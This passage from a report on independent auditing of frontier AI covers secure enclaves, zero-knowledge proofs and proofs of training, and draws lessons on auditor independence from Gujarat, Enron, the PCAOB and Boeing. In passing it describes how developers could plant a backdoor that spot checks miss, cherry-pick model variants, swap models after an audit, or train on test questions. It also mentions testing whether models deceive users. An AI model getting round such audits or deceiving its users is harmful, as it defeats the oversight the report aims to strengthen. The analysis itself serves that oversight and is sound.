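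### Clean teams, monitored devices and redactions

The established solutions rely on supervision and contracts. Auditors can work at the company's offices, or on laptops that the company issues and monitors. Brundage and colleagues also suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers. A firm that wants to buy a competitor needs to study the competitor's confidential files, but could misuse them if the deal fell through. So it appoints a *clean team*, whose members may read the files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. They work in a *clean room*, an isolated office or computer system. In an AI audit, three people might read the full training records in a clean room and tell their colleagues only whether the company had described them accurately.

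The auditor's test questions need protection too. The company can promise not to view, keep or train on them, and the auditor can plant *canaries* among them, which are made-up strings that appear nowhere else. If a later model can complete one of these strings, it has probably trained on the test. This check detects the problem only after the test has been spoiled.

To protect secrets, the auditor gives the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and publishes a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues want every report to say what the audit excluded and why. The published version should also explain its redactions, because readers can't otherwise tell whether one hides a password or a failed test. A useful statement might read: "At the company's request, we removed two pages on filter settings, which could help attackers. They contain no adverse findings." The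 auditor could also publish a hash of the full report, so that a regulator who later receives a copy can confirm that nobody has altered it. Readers who see only the published version still have to trust the auditor's description of the missing pages.

### The RUSI framework

Developers restrict access partly because nobody has properly mapped the security risks, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

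The framework has seven categories of risk: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities by someone who has learned how the developer built it, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that outlasts the audit. A matrix rates how much each type of access adds to each risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. Part of the matrix looks like this:

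| What the auditor can do | Theft | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send questions and read answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the internals, for example by fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Even letting people ask a model ordinary questions carries some risk of theft, because someone can train a copy on its answers. Models can also be exposed by accident. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the underlying files of its LLaMA model, and the whole model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

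The report lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. To prevent theft, for example, it recommends an environment from which nobody can export files, reviews of session logs, and a contract that requires the auditor to destroy its data afterwards. To prevent lingering access, it recommends credentials that expire automatically. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls and shares responsibility for nearly all the others with the auditor.

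Some of these controls would expose the auditor's tests to the developer. Hurel and colleagues would have the developer review patterns in the auditor's queries to prevent outsiders from reconstructing the model's capabilities, but it can hardly do so without learning something about the questions. Brundage and colleagues want a test environment in which the developer cannot observe the tests at all. No contract can satisfy both demands, but special hardware comes close to doing so.

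### How an audit in a secure enclave works

A *secure enclave* is a sealed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip, and the chip uses that secret to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. A signed message about what the enclave is running is called an *attestation*.

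Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask and colleagues describe similar procedures. Put together, they work roughly like this:

1. **Agree on the code.** The developer and the auditor read the program that will run the tests. Each builds it from source and notes the hash. Their hashes match only if the build is repeatable, which is where Huawei's products failed.
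2. **Measure the enclave.** As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before passing control to it. The chip signs the list of hashes. The enclave also creates a new pair of encryption keys and includes the public key in the signed list.
3. **Check the enclave.** Each party checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes are the expected ones. It also looks for a random number that it has just sent, which shows that nobody is replaying an old attestation.
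4. **Load the secrets.** Only now does the developer send its weights and the auditor its tests, both encrypted so that only this enclave can open them. The enclave hashes them.
5. **Run the tests.** The program puts the questions to the model and calculates a score.
6. **Sign the result.** The enclave signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. This goes into a public log.
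7. **Check the result.** Anyone can verify the signature and see, for instance, that model a41f scored 98.5% on a particular test set. The enclave shuts down and its memory keys disappear.

The developer also needs to control what leaves the enclave, since a malicious test program could report part of the weights as its "result". A percentage with one decimal place can take only 1,001 values, or about ten bits of information, which is far too little to reveal a model with billions of parameters. But an auditor who receives only a percentage can't investigate why the model failed. Reading the answers or studying the model's internal activity requires releasing more data, and the parties need to agree on a limit. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled way to release such data. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for use, but the proposed interface for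 inspecting models still needs to be built and tested.

Step 1 creates another problem because the code that runs a model can itself be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

### What the trials have measured

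Researchers have worked out far more than companies have put into practice, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes. Most trials so far have been small.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters in one of Amazon's enclaves. These enclaves had little memory and could not use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models, so the researchers had to compress the weights to four bits each. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the uncompressed version on a GPU. At those speeds, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens would take about 30 hours instead of 17 minutes. At the paper's prices, each token cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the enclave. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, since the enclave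 itself only about doubled the cost.

The compressed model also scored lower than the original on a standard knowledge test, 51.4% against 58.9%, though the two runs differed in other settings too. In the protocol, the enclave can compress the model itself and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the original, but the signature does not show that the two behave alike.

Newer GPUs can work inside enclaves. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The pilot used an NVIDIA H100 GPU and public substitutes for secret models and data. GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's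 tests. The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the computation took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The researchers cite a slowdown of less than 5% from the enclave, but did not measure it.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot fell short of the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 that it had achieved this goal with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a single H100. AVERI tested the model with questions that no model had processed before, taken from the reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions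 or the answers. According to *Double Blind Evals*, legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on privacy-preserving evaluation and hopes to base voluntary standards on the work.

Much larger models can run in enclaves too. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests that the think tank Pour Demain ran on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight GPUs. The enclave slowed the model by 6.7% in normal operation and by 33.4% when the auditor's tools were reading its internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service, but their explanation for the difference is plausible. They say the GPUs calculate at almost full speed inside an enclave, and the delay comes from encrypting traffic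 between the GPUs and the main processor. Normally the GPUs replay a recorded sequence of instructions, which needs little traffic. The auditor's tools work only if the processor sends each instruction separately, which needs more.

The tools for inspecting a model's internals slow it down substantially, even without an enclave. In Tinfoil's breakdown, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tools running and 2.168 seconds once the enclave was added for secrecy. The tools therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the added time.

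### What an enclave audit leaves on trust

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's signing keys leaked, a thief could forge attestations. Researchers have also repeatedly found weaknesses in secure hardware. Some leak information through timing or other side effects of a computation, and others let someone who controls the machine interfere with the enclave. Manufacturers fix many of these weaknesses, and the attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, so an auditor can refuse to use a machine whose software is out of date. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several makers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. But each chip then handles the secrets, and a flaw in any one could expose them.

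Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. This is reassuring when the cloud provider is a neutral third party. But in the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators also could not inspect all of the code, because removing Google's proprietary functions from it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its hash. Nothing suggests that Google misused its position, and the pilot protects well against questions accidentally leaking into training data. The pilot would be much weaker evidence in a dispute where the auditor suspected Google of cheating.

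Readers also have to trust the choice of test, because an enclave will sign a perfect score even if the test is far too easy. A developer could also run many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier developer that tried 27 private variants on the LMArena website, then called Chatbot Arena, and published the top scorer. The public log could prevent this if the agreed program withheld each score until the log had recorded it, so that readers would see all 27 attempts.

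Finally, the attestation identifies the model in the enclave, but the public may be using a different one. Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the public service in an enclave too. When the service starts, it hashes the weights and stops if they differ from the audited ones, and each answer comes with a signature that links it to the audit. The enclave also has to measure the system prompt and filters. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed proving which version of a model is running, and the workshop's report describes this as technically feasible and commercially useful. If a company serves the public from ordinary machines, the auditor has to rely on the statistical tests for model substitution. Nobody can offer AAL-4 yet, partly because it depends on hardware attestation.

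### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, an auditor would not have to trust the chip maker. A developer can use the proof to convince the auditor that it did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers used.

The developer first publishes a *commitment* to an AI model's weights, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them, as a hash does. The auditor then sends a question. The developer returns the answer with a proof, and the auditor's software checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer. If the check succeeds, the auditor can be almost certain that the committed weights produced that answer.

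Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Models spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying them in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The auditor can instead choose a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and test whether

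*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

which takes about three million. If *C* is wrong, this test reveals it at least half the time. After 20 tests with different lists, a false claim has less than one chance in a million of surviving. In this simple version the auditor sees all three matrices. Zero-knowledge proofs use cryptography to allow comparable checks on numbers that stay hidden.

The developer has to do far more work to produce a proof than to produce the answer. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system from 2024 as "orders of magnitude slower" than their approach. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as an answer, proving a five-second answer would take 83 minutes, and proving a test of 1,000 such answers would take 58 days on the same machine. At that speed, proving a whole evaluation of a large model makes little sense when an enclave can run it only a few per cent slower than normal.

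Spot checks are more realistic. A provider could publish a commitment to every answer it gives, and the auditor could later pick 100 at random and ask for proofs. If another model had written 10% of the answers, the chance that the sample would miss all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The check would also show whether the provider was using the committed model, at least during the period sampled.

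These proofs solve only half of the two-sided problem, because the developer has to read the auditor's questions to answer them. The developer can't adapt the committed model to the questions, but it can train its next model on them. Like an enclave, a proof also doesn't show that the questions were worth asking.

### Proofs of training

An auditor may also need to know how a model's weights were produced. A company might claim that it trained the model without patients' records or with less than a certain amount of computing power. A *proof of training* is evidence that a stated dataset and procedure produced a particular set of weights. Brundage and colleagues include it among the methods for AAL-3.

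One way to build such evidence is to re-run parts of the training. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and commits to them, to the data in the order the model saw it, and to the random numbers used. The auditor then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the run to check whether each starting checkpoint leads to the next one. If the developer had falsified 50 out of 1,000 stretches, the auditor would need to repeat about 60, or about 6% of the original computation, to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the false ones.

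If the developer had falsified only one stretch, the same 60 checks would find it 6% of the time. That is a serious gap, because a developer may need only a small amount of data to plant a backdoor. Chips also vary slightly in how they round numbers, so an honest re-run may not reproduce a checkpoint exactly. The auditor has to accept small mismatches, which a dishonest developer could try to exploit.

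The auditor needs the secret weights and data to repeat any part of the training, so it would have to work in an enclave or on the developer's premises. Even a complete proof covers only one model, so the auditor also needs compute accounting to find out whether the developer has trained others.

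## Who appoints, pays and inspects the auditor

A proof or an enclave can establish that a secret model scored 98% on a secret test, but someone still has to choose the test. Auditors also choose which records to sample, how to read an ambiguous log entry and how to word the public summary. An auditor who wants to keep a client can favour the company slightly in each choice without writing anything false, and readers who can't see the evidence are unlikely to notice. They can, however, find out who picked the auditor, who paid, and whether anyone checks its work. Some of the best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in India.

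### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm. Originally, each plant chose and paid the firm. The rules looked strict in other respects. Audit teams needed members with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed a false report.

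Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and left a random half under the old system. For the other half they changed four things:

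1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

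Under the old system, 29% of auditors' readings were within the legal pollution limit when the repeat reading was above it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. According to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the experimenters' research network, J-PAL, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, when 59% actually did.

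The same audit firms reported more truthfully when they had less to lose by it, so the improvement was not just a result of the new system attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the pool paid them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even with repeat checks, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. Reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, though something else could have changed at the same time. The repeat checks probably deterred auditors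 more than their 20% rate suggests, because an auditor who invented the figures for ten plants would have had only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a fall that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. The size is uncertain, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of plants within the limits barely rose. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, as one would expect, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them and they therefore had the most to lose from more honest reports.

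In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software that gives neither the regulator nor the auditor any choice. India has since adopted national rules that also require random assignment and bar auditors with financial, family or past consulting ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

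### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports to many small clients, whereas the American energy company Enron was a large client that paid high fees to its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work.

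In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to do so. In their notes they recorded concern about Enron's accounting and that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Enron complained about an in-house Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, and soon after the meeting Andersen took him off Enron matters. By November Enron had admitted overstating its profits by nearly $600 million over about four years, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

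The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so measuring dependence by a client's share of the whole firm's income would not have revealed a problem. The pressure fell on the Houston office and the partners whose careers depended on the account. An AI auditor that publishes only its total income from each developer could hide the same problem.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made the lead partner rotate off after five years. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor. If someone from the audit team takes a top financial job at the client, the audit firm generally has to give up the audit for a year. Duflo and colleagues note that three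 former heads of the securities regulator, the SEC, also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Every year it inspects the firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects the rest at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and some at random, then review parts of the auditor's work, such as the testing of revenue. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report. PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* explains that such a finding means the auditor signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it.

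The board's latest inspection results, published in August 2026, look much better than earlier ones. The table gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
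| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all the firms that the PCAOB inspected, including many small ones, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

These percentages do not represent audits in general, because inspectors focus on audits that are more likely to have problems. A deficiency also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, published by the Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own body, states that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. Still, more than twenty years after Enron, inspectors found that one in five of the audits they examined at the four largest firms lacked enough evidence, which investors would have had little chance of knowing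 without inspections.

The fall to 8% may also reflect changes at the inspector, as George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, suggests in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He calculates that earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and puts the odds of so large a one-year drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and the law keeps those challenges secret. Kramer concedes that his explanation is speculative, EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and the public can't tell who is right. Further changes are likely, because the board's chair has outlined plans to revamp the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB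 chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

An inspector of AI auditors should therefore publish how it chose the audits it reviewed and how many draft findings it dropped or softened after an objection. It could do this without naming clients.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The 737 MAX investigations examined a more extreme arrangement, in which the manufacturer's own staff did much of the checking on the regulator's behalf. American law has long let the FAA delegate certification work. When Boeing developed the aircraft, it selected and managed the employees who acted as the FAA's authorised representatives. They could approve documents and test results in the agency's name, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions.

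The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that, in a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff had discussed describing the new flight-control software as an extension of an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed with that approach. The committee also found that some of the representatives knew about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, but didn't tell the FAA. The pilot judged that such a delay could be catastrophic. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

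The FAA had practical reasons to delegate. In 2019 its acting head told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Manufacturers' engineers also know the aircraft better than anyone else. When Congress reformed the system in December 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each representative individually and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with the representatives' work.

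AI auditors will face the same temptation to rely on the company's own testers, who know the model best and already have the tools running. That can be reasonable if the auditor repeats a sample of the tests. The testers also need a way to reach the auditor without going through their managers, and some protection if they use it. Otherwise the auditor may receive a file that is accurate but omits a problem the testers knew about.

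### Appointing and paying AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose most of the safeguards that other industries have tried. They want an accreditation programme with tiers and specialties, disclosure of financial relationships, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw accreditation.

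Accreditation is probably the easiest of these to introduce, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests that it does little on its own. The auditors there already had certificates, qualified staff and a limit on how long they could keep a client. Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent, but the auditor also needs a reason to be honest.

Applying the Gujarat package to AI would take some adaptation.

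| In Gujarat | A version for AI | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An outside body draws the auditor from accredited firms that have no conflict of interest | Few firms qualify, and a new one may need months to learn a company's systems |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Developers pay a levy to that body, which pays the auditor | Audits differ greatly in size, so one flat fee would be too low for some and too high for others |
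| Repeat readings | A second team repeats a sample of the tests on a stored copy of the model | Results vary by chance, and the developer must have kept the model |
| Bonus for accuracy | Part of the fee depends on how well the two sets of results agree | Two teams can agree because both missed the same problem |

I would not use the accuracy bonus in AI audits. A second instrument can measure how much a plant's chimney pollutes, but nobody has an equivalent measurement of whether a model would deceive its users. Auditors paid for agreement might stick to safe, standard tests. The PCAOB's question, whether the auditor had enough evidence for its conclusion, works better because an inspector can answer it without knowing whether the conclusion is true.

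Inspectors would also have to check a larger share of the work than in Gujarat. A one-in-five chance of a check deters an auditor with many clients, but if an auditor examines one AI company a year, a careless audit would go unchecked 80% of the time. With so few frontier developers, an inspector could review part of every audit.

Even a non-profit that takes no fee, such as METR in its investigation at OpenAI, needs the AI company to give it access and invite it back. An outside body that controlled only the payments would therefore leave the company with much of its influence over the auditor. That body should also decide who does the next audit, and the company should have to give that auditor the agreed access.

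The central pool would be cheap. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so auditing six companies once each would cost at least $6 million. Until a government creates such a body, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent analysis of the quality of existing audits. Some of that money would still come from the companies under audit, so the funders would need to give up any say over which audits the analysts examine.

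### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, the most immediate commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies settled the first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

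| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

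Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. It would also hire that auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so the auditor may check the company against rules the company wrote for itself.

Even the auditor's task is unclear. The accord calls for outsiders to assess whether a company's controls work. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* instead has the internal team and the auditor "monitor model safety". These tasks require different people and different access, because checking controls is periodic work familiar to accountants, while monitoring models is continuous technical work.

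According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Washington is considering giving the accord legal force. A discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

Illinois has gone further than the federal government by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require this. The yearly requirement prevents a company from skipping the audit in a bad year, but doesn't by itself keep the company from looking for a lenient auditor.

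California and New York require large AI developers to disclose safety information, but not to hire an auditor. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, which may be not at all. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Under both laws, an auditor would have published claims to check and incident reports to compare with a company's records.

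In the EU, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. The Code allows exceptions, for instance if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code's eighth commitment requires only that someone be responsible for giving the board assurance about the company's wider risk management. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers can choose who does this, so it could be an in-house team. They also found little evidence at the time that anyone was giving assurance on governance across a whole AI company, as opposed to testing particular models or certifying security.

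### What the audit firms want

Some of the accord's sharpest critics are firms that hope to do the audits. Avani Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One of Desai's examples is a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then gives them a favourable report. The accord does not rule out this arrangement, which is close to what Andersen did at Enron.

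Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, transparent methods and independent review of the assessors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, similarly calls for rules. It argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from cheaper, less careful rivals.

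Both firms would gain from strict entry requirements. Schellman already has accreditation to sell, and a rule modelled on existing certificates could shut out small research groups that know far more about how models misbehave. But their main complaint is sound. The price-cutting the commentary warns about happened in Gujarat, where auditors undercut one another until the usual price no longer covered the work.

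Independence can also be defined. The EU's Digital Services Act, under which BDO audited X, bars auditors who have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years and forbids fees that depend on the result. These rules don't go as far as Gujarat's, because the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, but the White House could have put them into the accord in a paragraph.

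Basing auditors' qualifications on what each audit requires would guard against the firms' self-interest. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified for everything. An accountant can check whether two managers approved a release, and an alignment researcher can judge whether a test would have caught a deceptive model. A consortium could supply both kinds of skill, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, provided the report identifies who was responsible for each conclusion.

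### Private or government auditors

A government auditor doesn't need to win clients, and it can have legal powers to demand documents and punish refusals. Brundage and colleagues still favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they doubt that governments alone would have enough technical expertise, staff and speed. The FAA's dependence on Boeing's engineers supports this doubt, and so does the Gujarat High Court's decision to introduce private audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution standards.

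Government inspectors can also come under political pressure. A new administration replaced most of the PCAOB's board and shrank its budget within about a year. An AI inspector would be at least as exposed, because governments buy AI systems and often want their own country's developers to win. A dedicated levy and fixed terms for board members would help, though the PCAOB's own levy did not prevent the budget cuts.

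In the system Gujarat eventually adopted, private firms take the measurements, while the state decides which firm visits each plant and what the plant pays. I think that is the best starting point for AI too. Private and non-profit teams would examine the models and the companies, and a public body would appoint them, pay them from a levy and inspect their work. Governments could keep for themselves the tests that need classified knowledge, such as those on nuclear weapons. The main drawback is that the public body becomes a single point of failure, so its own decisions need to be public.

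### Are there enough auditors?

The most practical objection to measures such as random assignment and cooling-off periods is that too few people can audit frontier developers. Random assignment does little to ensure independence if only three teams can audit a developer and two of them have worked for it. Cooling-off periods make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies they would audit, as Brundage did at OpenAI.

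Staffing audits of the handful of leading developers looks manageable, though. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years of work. Similar projects at all six companies that signed the accord would take twelve person-years. A full audit covers much more than that pilot, but even if it took five times the effort, about sixty full-time specialists could audit all six companies in a year. The shortage would become serious if lawmakers extended the same duty to hundreds of smaller developers, which is a reason to start with the largest.

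Better terms can also attract more auditors. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, the fee was nearly twice the usual price, and more auditors applied than the researchers needed. Higher fees will take longer to attract AI auditors, because AI specialists take longer to train and developers can outbid most auditors for them. In the meantime, cooling-off rules could be narrower for junior staff. A junior employee who worked on a company's image generator might audit its cyber defences after a few months, but shouldn't audit the image generator for several years, or any part of the company while still holding its shares.

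Developers can also use a shortage of evaluators as an excuse. The EU Code's exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator is reasonable while the field is small, but a developer that offers a low fee and a week of access won't find one however many there are. Developers that use the exception should have to publish the fee, access and time they offered, and who turned them down.

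## What real AI audits have been able to verify

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to hire outside auditors to check some of their recruitment software for bias. This was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and researchers have since studied its results. The auditors had an exact formula to apply, but outsiders could not tell which employers the law covered. METR, by contrast, had no formula for judging the results of its work at Anthropic and OpenAI, though everyone knew which company it was examining.

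### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", which score or sort job applicants and candidates for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

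For a tool that selects people, the auditor works out the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, and does the same for combinations of the two. It then calculates an *impact ratio* for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 400 women, and passes 200 of the men and 172 of the women to the next round. The selection rates are 50% and 43%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.43 ÷ 0.50 = 0.86. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. This tool would pass that test, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 could meet the city's requirement by publishing that figure, though it might then face a claim under other discrimination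 laws.

Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, but they could easily disagree about "systemic risks" under the EU's Digital Services Act. The ratio still depends on which applicants the auditor counts. If another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool passed 80 of them, the auditor would have to leave them out. If they were in fact 100 men, of whom 60 passed, and 100 women, of whom 20 passed, the full rates would be 260 ÷ 500 = 52% for men and 192 ÷ 500 = 38.4% for women. The ratio would drop to 0.74, below the four-fifths line.

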